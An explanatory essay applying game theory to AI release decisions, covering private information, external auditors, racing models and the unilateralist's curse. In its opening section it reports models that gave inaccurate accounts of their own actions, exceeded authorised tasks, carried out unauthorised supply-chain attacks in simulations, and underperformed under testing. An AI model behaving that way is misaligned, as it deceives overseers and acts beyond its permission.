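# Private information, safety decisions and external auditors in AI development

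## The release decision: who knows what, and who bears the harm

AI developers test a new model before they release it, and their own staff see the results first. The developer then decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or do more safety work and test again. That decision affects customers, competitors, governments and people who never use the model, most of whom have not seen the evidence behind it. Some of these parties have evidence that the developer lacks. Economists analyse situations like this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what several parties do. The relevant branch covers games in which the parties know different things.

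OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026, when it was preparing to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model showed more of what the company described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Nearly two months later, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before the stock-market debut of its rival Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

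When a company holds back a release, outsiders can infer fairly little from that decision alone. The company may have found a severe problem, or a mild one that failed a strict standard. If it later goes ahead with the release, its test results may have improved, or it may have lowered its standard.

### What is hidden, and from whom

A developer knows more than outsiders do about what its systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The paper also points to a circularity in the law. Whether a rule covers a developer depends on facts such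 as training compute and capability, but regulators often cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until they have shown that the rule covers it. Competitors also lack this information, though perhaps to a lesser degree, because they build similar systems.

A developer can be open about what a model does well without disclosing how it fails. Developers know which safety problems came up during training and how the model scored on internal evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders also have little chance of noticing near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not.

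Outsiders also know little about how much work a developer put into safeguards, how well those safeguards hold up, and who inside the company can stop a launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance among the things developers could reveal about models they run internally. Unlike the other hidden facts, the amount of safety work is the developer's choice, and the developer may choose differently if it expects someone to look.

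The developer's own priorities are probably the hardest of these to observe. They include the weight it gives to profit, to being first, and to harm to strangers. Published safety policies offer some guidance, since several companies state capability levels above which they will add safeguards or withhold a model. But no test of a model can show how its maker would act if a rival were about to launch.

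A fact can be hidden from some parties but not others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report details of training runs only to governments. They would report risk assessments, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information themselves. The proposal limits who receives what because there are legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping attackers from learning about weaknesses.

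The developer also lacks information. It does not know how far along its rivals are, what their tests of similar models have found, or when they plan to launch. Kolt and colleagues note that one organisation may have long experience of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) while another has worked out how to limit malicious use, so they can learn from each other. Government specialists in national security may recognise a dangerous capability that a software company would overlook, and they can propose tests for it.

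Outside evaluators can have evidence that the developer's own tests do not provide. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, it reported a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulations and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The two results are compatible because the tests posed different situations, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had a more favourable view of the model.

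Some facts about a model are unknown to everyone, including its developer. The *International AI Safety Report* treats gaps in scientific understanding as a separate problem from information asymmetries. It notes that evaluations predict real-world behaviour poorly and that models sometimes underperform when tested. Disclosure can't fill these gaps, because developers can only share what they know.

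### Types, signals and equilibrium

Game theorists call everything a player privately knows its *type*. A developer's type might consist of its capability, its test results and its priorities. Other players cannot see the type, but they can assign a probability to each possible type. A *strategy* is a plan that gives an action for each possible type, such as "release after a clean test, hold after a bad one".

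An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, given what it knows. John Harsanyi worked out the version for games with private information in the late 1960s. An equilibrium is not necessarily desirable. Two developers may both rush in equilibrium, although each would prefer that both took their time.

A *signal* is evidence about an unknown fact that is right more often than chance but can be wrong. Players use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs after a signal. Suppose that 25 of every 100 tracts of seabed hold oil, and that a geological survey reads positive for 80% of the tracts with oil and 20% of the dry ones. The survey then reads positive for 20 tracts with oil and 15 dry ones. Since 20 of these 35 tracts hold oil, a company with a positive reading raises its estimate that its tract holds oil from 25% (the *prior*) to 57% (the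 *posterior*). Although the survey is fairly accurate, the company still has a 43% chance of drilling a dry hole, because dry tracts are three times as common as tracts with oil.

The most thorough tests of how well people conform to this theory come from auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reviewed them in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), its background paper to that year's economics prize. The paper reports that equilibrium theory reliably predicts the direction in which behaviour changes when circumstances change, but that inexperienced bidders often fail to play equilibrium strategies. It describes equilibrium as mainly a theory of players who have had a chance to learn or to coordinate their expectations. Major AI releases are few and each involves a new system, so developers may have had less practice than the theory assumes.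 This seems a good reason to trust the models more for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### Private values and common values

Two collectors bid for a painting that each wants to hang at home and never resell. Each knows what the painting is worth to herself, but knows only that the other's valuation lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half her valuation. For example, if a collector values the painting at 80 and expects her rival to bid half of the rival's own valuation, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/50 and gains her 80 − *b* if it wins. Her expected gain is the product of the two, which is largest at *b* = 40.

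Now suppose she learns that her rival values the painting at only 30, and so will bid 15. She will cut her bid to just above 15, but the painting is still worth 80 to her. When players have *private values* like this, other people's information may change what a player expects them to do, and therefore what she does, but not how she values her own options.

An oil field of unknown size is different. Suppose two companies survey the same tract with the 80%-accurate method described above, and their errors are independent. One company gets a positive reading, which gives it an estimate of 57%. Its estimate would rise to 84% if it learned that the other company's reading was also positive, and fall back to 25% if it learned that the other reading was negative. The competitor's reading therefore affects what the tract is worth to the company, regardless of how the competitor will bid. Economists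 call this *common values*, because all bidders face the same unknown fact.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that most real auctions mix private and common values, and AI development probably does too. A developer's cost of safety work is close to a private value, because rivals can use it to predict the developer's next move but not to assess the hazards of their own models. Evidence that a widely used training method makes models deceive their overseers would be a common-value signal for every company that uses the method. Often nobody can say at first which kind of evidence a test has produced. The behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might have come from something peculiar to that training run, in which case other developers could ignore it, or from a tendency that their next models will share.

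Common values differ from *common interest*, in which all parties rank the outcomes alike. The oil companies have common values but opposed interests, since each wants the tract for itself. AI developers can be in the same position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that each choose how fast to develop. Once the more capable firm's system passes a safety threshold, a disaster becomes possible, which would permanently end both firms' profits. If neither firm knew exactly where that threshold lay and each had run its own tests, each would have reason to want the other's results while still hoping to win the market.

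Common values, which concern whose evidence is informative, also differ from an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who decides. A factory that knowingly pollutes a river imposes an externality even if every fact about the pollution is public. The oil companies have common values even though only the winner pays for a dry hole. In AI the two often occur together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so its competitors would bear much of the harm. Those competitors may also hold evidence about how risky the carelessness is.

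### A numerical case

An example shows how a developer and an outsider can disagree even when they agree on every fact. Suppose a developer has a finished model, and everyone knows that the prior probability of it being dangerous is 10%. If the developer releases the model and it is safe, the developer earns 10. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 40 through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. Society, including the developer, gains 10 from a safe release and loses 190 from a dangerous one. Holding the model back gives everyone 0. The units are arbitrary, and the figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

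| | Release, model safe | Release, model dangerous | Hold | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +10 | −40 | 0 | 20% |
| Society as a whole | +10 | −190 | 0 | 5% |

Write *p* for the probability of danger. The developer's expected payoff from release is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 20%. For society the expected payoff is

10(1 − *p*) − 190*p* = 10 − 200*p*,

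which is positive only below 5%. These figures are the *release thresholds*, the probabilities of danger above which each party would rather hold the model back. In general, a party that gains *G* from a safe release and loses *L* from a dangerous one has a threshold of *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose an *external auditor*, a person or body outside the developer that checks its systems, practices or claims, counts all the harm. At probabilities below 5%, the auditor and the developer both favour release, and above 20% both favour holding. In the *range of disagreement* between these thresholds, the developer would release and the auditor would hold. The prior of 10% is in this range, and at that probability release has an expected gain of 5 for the developer and an expected loss of 10 for society.

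The whole difference comes from the 150 units of loss that fall on other people. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses the same structure to model firms that deploy AI agents. A compromised agent can spread damage to customers, partners and critical infrastructure, and the model's regulator subtracts that outside loss from the firm's profit before deciding how much deployment to allow.

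This example simplifies by assuming that a developer loses nothing by delaying a launch. In practice, it may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If the delay loses it 5 units, the developer will prefer release at any probability of danger below 30%. If those 5 units go to the competitor, society's threshold stays at 5%, and the range of disagreement widens from 15 percentage points to 25.

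The other simplification is that the developer can only release or hold. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems. It finds that defenders do better when the developer gives them access before the public than under either immediate release or a complete embargo. For cyber capabilities, leaving staged access out of the simple case therefore looks like a serious omission. The omission matters less where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, since early users would be exposed to it too.

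### A gap in information and a gap in aims

An external auditor might be closing either of two gaps. One is a gap in information, where the developer and the auditor have seen different evidence and so estimate the danger differently. Suppose the developer puts the danger at 3%, but the auditor has results that would raise any reasonable person's estimate to 30%. Sharing the results is enough to make the developer hold back the model in its own interest, because 30% is above its threshold of 20%. Information can also flow the other way, when the auditor verifies what the developer already knows and passes its conclusions to the public or a regulator.

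The other is a gap in *aims*. If the developer and the auditor both put the danger at 10%, they still disagree about what to do, even though neither has anything left to tell the other. A finding changes the developer's choice only when it moves the developer's estimate across the 20% threshold. Within the range where the two disagree, changing the outcome requires changing the developer's payoffs or giving the decision to someone else.

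The gap in information can widen the gap in aims. The talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem* argues that market pressure, liability law and regulation may all be too weak because of information asymmetries, and that competition can then push safety investment below the social optimum. In the example, the developer's loss of 40 depends partly on what outsiders can see. Customers can't abandon a product over a danger they never hear about, and courts struggle to assign blame for harm that nobody can trace. If outsiders could trace every harm and charge the developer for it, the developer's loss would rise to 190 and the two thresholds would be the same. So disclosure may indirectly narrow the gap in aims, even if it doesn't change the developer's estimate.

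Some disagreement fits neither description. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) allows players to hold different beliefs about how expensive safety is, but each player knows what the others believe, so nobody is hiding anything. Two experts may read the same test report and reach estimates of 2% and 10% because they started from different views of the technology. The numerical case rules this out by assuming a shared prior, and debates about AI risk suggest that this is a strong assumption.

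It is also an assumption that the auditor maximises total benefit minus total harm. This is a natural standard for an economist, but it may not be what auditors do. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. None of this requires the auditor to add up benefits and harms. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own policy has in effect adopted the developer's threshold, so any remaining disagreement between them is about facts.

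Even an auditor who weighs benefits against harms could arrive at a different threshold. The 5% figure assumes that the developer captures the entire gain from a safe release. If users gained a further 20, society's gain would be 30 and the threshold would be about 14%, greatly narrowing the range of disagreement. If the total gain exceeded 47.5, the auditor would be more willing to release than the developer. An auditor who ignored benefits would object to any release that carried some risk. Auditors' concern for their fees and reputations may also lead them to depart from any of these standards in their reports.

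## Private values: safety choices when a rival's strength is hidden

How much safety work a developer does before a launch depends partly on how strong it thinks its competitors are. A developer that is far ahead can take its time, while one with a rival close behind may lose the market if it tests for another month. The rival's strength is a private value because knowing it would not tell the developer how dangerous its own model is. In the models below, the effect of revealing every developer's strength depends on the kind of race, and in some races a disaster becomes more likely.

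### A race that the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team draws a capability *c* at random, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. One team's draw says nothing about another's.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*.
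3. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

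Armstrong and colleagues solve the race under three assumptions about what the teams know. With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are these, with 1 as the ceiling in each case:

| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | *µ*/(2*e*) for both teams |
| Only their own capability | *c*/(1 + *e*) for a team with capability *c* |
| Both capabilities | *Δ*/*e* for the winner, where *Δ* is its lead in capability |

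When *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, teams that know nothing both choose full safety. If one team lowered its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning would rise by *ε*/2. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it would gain *ε*/2 on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry an extra danger of *ε*, which reduces its average payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

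If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. This has the same structure as the painting auction in the previous section. A team's capability corresponds to a collector's valuation, its score to her bid, and its safety to what she gains if she wins, her valuation minus her bid. Each collector bids half her valuation, so each team's score is half its capability, and the other half is left as safety.

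When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can work out exactly how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. The weaker team could score at most 1.2, and only by dropping all precautions. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.4, which also gives it a score of 1.2. If it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it and still have a chance of avoiding disaster. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.4, the leader can take full precautions, score 0.6 and stay ahead.

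| Chance of disaster (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Capabilities 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible draws | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Revealing capabilities makes the race with the close rival much more dangerous and the race with the distant rival safe. Revealing them does harm on average here, because the leader takes some risk whenever its lead is below 1, which happens in three quarters of draws.

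In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, for instance, the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. The abstract's claim that the danger increases the more teams know about capabilities is broader than these results.

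When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, even if both are strong. As *µ* rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/*µ*², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/*µ*. So at *e* = 1 and *µ* = 4, the risk is 8% with private information and 23% with public information. When *µ* is low, weak winners are common and secrecy loses this advantage.

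The finding that ignorance is safest seems hard to use, because developers test their own models and outsiders can at most keep them from learning about each other. Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information case on the grounds that organisations know their own resources but not how hard advanced AI is to build. This is a fair description of the field in 2013, but all teams face the same difficulty, so each could learn about its own prospects from another's progress. The assumption of independent draws rules this out. The comparison between private and public information seems more relevant to policy.

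### When luck can beat a lead

In this model, the slightest advantage in score wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs and the random capabilities but add an element of luck. They write about two states developing a military technology, though the mathematics applies equally to firms. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first competitor wins with probability

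exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

As before, revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they find they are far apart, and to cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. Here, however, the balance between these effects depends on decisiveness, *m*. In a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When *m* is close to 0, cutting corners hardly helps anyone to win, so both competitors take full precautions whatever they know.

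The case of two equal rivals shows why luck helps so much when capabilities are public. The payoffs imply an equilibrium safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and a lower *m* means that luck matters more. With an enmity of 0.9, safety is 11% when *m* is 20 and 37% when *m* is 6, and it reaches 100% once *m* falls to about 2.2. Under public information, the most dangerous races therefore improve fastest as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are private, a weak competitor doesn't know whether its rival is equally weak or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks in case the race is close and reacts less to a change in *m*.

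Luck also lets the weaker competitor win more often, which adds risk because weaker competitors tend to be less careful. With public information, this effect is too small to outweigh the increase in precautions.

High decisiveness does not by itself make public information the more dangerous option. The example with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1 is a perfectly decisive race, and public information is safer there. For two competitors in a perfectly decisive race, the formulas by Armstrong and colleagues allow the boundary to be worked out. If *µ* is at least 1 + *e*, public information is more dangerous when

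*µ* > [(1 + *e*)² + *e*²] / (3*e*).

In the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues, (1 + *e*) is cubed in this condition rather than squared, which looks like a mistake. The cube would put the boundary at *µ* = 3 when *e* = 1, but public information is more dangerous at *µ* = 2, as in the worked case above. With the square, the boundary is at *µ* = 1.67 for an enmity of 0.5, and public information is not safer at any value of *µ* for an enmity of 1.

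At an enmity of 0.9, the boundary is at about *µ* = 1.44, which happens to be the value used in the simulation. In a perfectly decisive race with those numbers, both conditions carry a risk of just over 49%, so the gap that opens above *m* = 6 should close again as *m* becomes very large. The exact switching point is probably best treated as illustrative.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins, and find that public information is more dangerous than private information if enmity or *µ* is high enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm this for decisive races, but show that the result reverses when luck plays a large enough part in who wins. Both papers find that competitors are at least as safe when they know nobody's capability as when they know only their own.

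It is not obvious which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search a wide space of ideas. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it pressed ahead in secret. Companies that build each AI system by enlarging the methods behind the last one seem closer to the high-decisiveness case. But several of them sell similar systems at the same time, so coming second may hurt them much less than the models' higher values of enmity imply.

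The article's historical evidence is suggestive at best. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented this build-up. They contrast it with the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which showed the two countries were close and set off the space race. But they chose these few cases to illustrate a theory, and the cases mostly show how fast each side built, not how many precautions it skipped.

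*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simplified race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. If people who fall behind take more risks, publishing a large gap might not lead them to relax. The experiment isn't a direct test of either model, because its races lasted at least five rounds and players could hope to catch up.

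These results are relevant to auditing because an auditor who publishes capability scores moves a race from private towards public information. They offer little evidence about an auditor who publishes how much safety work each company has done, because in both models competitors choose their safety levels at the same time and never see each other's choice, even when capabilities are public.

### Hidden priorities

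A developer may also be unsure how much its rivals want to win. Two companies with equally good models could differ in how much danger they would accept to launch first. Like a rival's strength, its appetite for risk is a private value.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies rivals whose priorities differ. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins a prize with probability

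*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*ₙ^α),

where *x*ᵢ is how loose its restrictions are and *α* is how strongly the contest rewards power. With *α* = 3, a player whose restrictions are 10% looser than those of a single rival has a 57% chance of winning. A catastrophe costs each player 1, losing costs nothing, and winning is worth *π*, which differs between players.

Polborn finds that all players choose the same restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), however much their priorities differ. The level they can sustain depends only on the player who most wants to win. Suppose there are two players, *α* is 3, and the danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. If winning is worth 0.01 to each of them, the probability of catastrophe is 0.7% in the safest equilibrium. If winning is worth 0.1 to one of them, the probability rises to 6.7%, and the more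 cautious player loosens its restrictions to match. There is always a worse equilibrium, in which everyone drops all restrictions because everyone else has.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the least restrained player alone determines the danger. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival then lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it might as well loosen them to match. The assumption may be reasonable for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause. It is less convincing for harms that fall mainly on each developer's own customers, because a careful company protects its own customers whatever its rivals do.

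Cautious players have more reason to hold back under other assumptions about whose carelessness affects the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider states that differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. A state that fears disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival fears disaster less than when its rival fears it equally. But its precautions still make its own victory safer, so it has no general reason to copy its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the danger increases under all three information conditions when the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own restraint, and losers, who tend to be less careful, contribute more of the risk.

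Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. When he adds a cost for building a more powerful technology, players with similar priorities still choose the same level, but a player who cares much less about winning may choose a lower one. So the result is weaker if greater capability requires expensive chips and staff, as it generally does in AI.

The players in this model know each other's priorities, whereas real developers mostly have to guess. Polborn's reasoning can be extended to that case. Suppose every developer expects the others to choose a certain level of restriction. Nobody gains from being stricter, for the same reason as before. Nobody gains from being looser either, provided that even the most reckless player who *might* be in the race would keep to that level. A group of cautious developers could therefore settle on loose restrictions because none can rule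 out that another is reckless. Equilibria with unequal restrictions may also exist when priorities are hidden, so this outcome is only a possibility. Still, a developer able to prove that it is cautious might make the whole group safer.

Changing teams' priorities may be easier than revealing them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The pledge makes winning matter less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If both teams in the worked case pledged half the prize to causes that each values as highly as its own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. With public capabilities, the risk of disaster would fall from 42% to 23%. This requires every team to sign up and to believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that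 the second condition is demanding, because a winner with enormous profits might have the power to obstruct the courts.

### More competitors

A regulator that can't observe developers' strengths or priorities can still count the developers. Whether having more developers increases the danger depends on the theoretical model.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public. It also raises the risk when no team knows any capability, even its own, unless safety is already at its maximum. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At *µ* = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to about 1%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

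Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals, as long as nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. In the example where winning is worth 0.1 to the most eager player, the risk falls from 6.7% with two players to 4.5% with five. It falls because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player, since it still destroys everyone.

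Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms, even though Polborn worked on both papers. In their model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

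The difference probably comes from what a firm gives up by being careful. In Polborn's earlier model, time plays no role, and a firm mainly considers whether slightly looser restrictions would change who wins. In the later model, a firm that spends on safety also loses time, and each additional rival makes it more likely that someone else finishes first. The later model seems closer to the decision facing AI companies that divide computing power and researchers between capability and safety. It would fit less well if safety work also made AI systems more useful, because speed and safety would then no longer compete for the same resources.

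In the later model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete for the prize. This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. Public statements of concern are therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave in a race.

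Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and increase it when the number is above. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer when it arrives because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limits on computing power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry, even though they could help in a crowded one.

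Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals then slow down too. This depends on the rivals believing the commitment. Knowing that the firm is careful today is of limited use to them if it could shift resources back to speed tomorrow unnoticed.

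## Common values: when each developer holds evidence about the same danger

Three developers have each trained a model with the same new method, and nobody knows whether the method makes models dangerous. All three start from a 10% probability that it does. Each runs its own test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The tests' errors are independent. One developer's test doesn't flag its model, but the other two developers' tests flag theirs.

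Of every 1,000 methods like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would come back clear for 20 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones, so a developer with a clear result puts the probability of danger at 20/830, or 2.4%. This is below both release thresholds in the earlier example, 20% for the developer and 5% for society. The developer releases its model, and an auditor who had seen only this result would agree with the release.

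If the three developers shared their results, all of them would hold. One clear result and two alarms would come up for 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 of the dangerous methods and 900 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 8.1 of the safe ones. The probability of danger is therefore 12.8/20.9, or about 61%. The developer that released did so because it had only one of the three results, not because it was reckless or bad at statistics.

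Sharing evidence can also lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A developer with an alarm puts the probability of danger at 47% and doesn't release. If it learned that the other two developers had clear results, its estimate would fall to 4.2%, which is low enough for both the developer and society to favour release.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a general version of this problem. Their argument has four premises:

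1. Several actors can each take some action alone, and none of them can stop the others.
2. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm overall, and its value is the same whoever takes it.
3. Each estimates that value with an independent error, which is as likely to be too high as too low.
4. Each acts if its own estimate is positive.

The most optimistic estimate therefore decides what happens. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, even though the average tends to get closer to it.

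Suppose that an action's true value is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly thinks the action is worthwhile if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* actors makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*,

which is 58% for five actors and 82% for ten. There is no matching problem with good actions. If the true value is +1, at least one of the five will almost certainly see that the action is worthwhile, and one is enough.

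The opposite problem arises when any one party can block an action. If five reviewers can each veto a launch and do so whenever their own estimate of its value is negative, they will block 58% of launches whose true value is +1. Requiring approval from every one of several auditors before a model is released would have this fault.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Whether they were wrong is still debatable, but their decision alone made the mechanism public, despite the four governments' restraint.

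Some of the argument's premises fit AI better than others. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so one developer can decide for everyone. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it, which limits the damage. Companies that compete for profit don't have the common interest that the argument assumes, but dropping that assumption generally makes release more likely. The argument is useful mainly because it isolates the effect of the gap in information, showing that even developers with a common interest can release too much.

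The *winner's curse* in auctions is closely related to the unilateralist's curse. When several companies bid for an oil tract of unknown size, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. A company that bids its own estimate therefore overpays on average. Bidders each want the tract for themselves and only the winner loses money, whereas under the unilateralist's curse everyone wants the same outcome and one party's mistake harms them all. A developer may face a version of both, so if it has a market to itself because its rivals held back, it should ask what their tests found.

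### What restraint by others implies

Experienced bidders can avoid the winner's curse by working out what the tract would be worth if their own estimate were the highest, and bidding less. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the unilateralist's curse in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*. He accepts the formal result by Bostrom and colleagues but objects to a common reading of it, that any group of well-meaning actors would suffer the curse. The fourth premise is that each one acts on its own estimate, which is generally not an equilibrium if the actors are rational.

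Suppose the three developers share all gains and losses, a safe release is worth 10 and a dangerous one −40, and one release has the same effect as three. The developer with the clear result knows that its choice makes no difference if another developer releases, so it should consider only the case in which the other two hold. If they follow their own tests, they hold only after alarms, and the probability of danger is then 61%. The developer should therefore hold too, even though its own test was clear and it has not seen the others' results.

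But if every developer reasoned like this and always held, the others' holding would no longer reveal anything about their tests. After a clear result, a developer's estimate would return to 2.4%, and it should release. In equilibrium, each developer therefore randomises after a clear result, releasing 82% of the time with these numbers. If the other two hold, its estimate then rises from 2.4% to 20%, where it is indifferent between releasing and holding.

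| How the three developers decide | Chance that somebody releases if the method is dangerous | Chance that somebody releases if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 49% | 99.9% |
| Each allows for what the others' restraint implies | 42% | 98% |
| One named developer decides for all | 20% | 90% |
| They share results, or vote | 10% | 97% |

Rational inference removes only a small part of the danger here. The last row covers both sharing and voting because both lead to release unless at least two tests raise an alarm.

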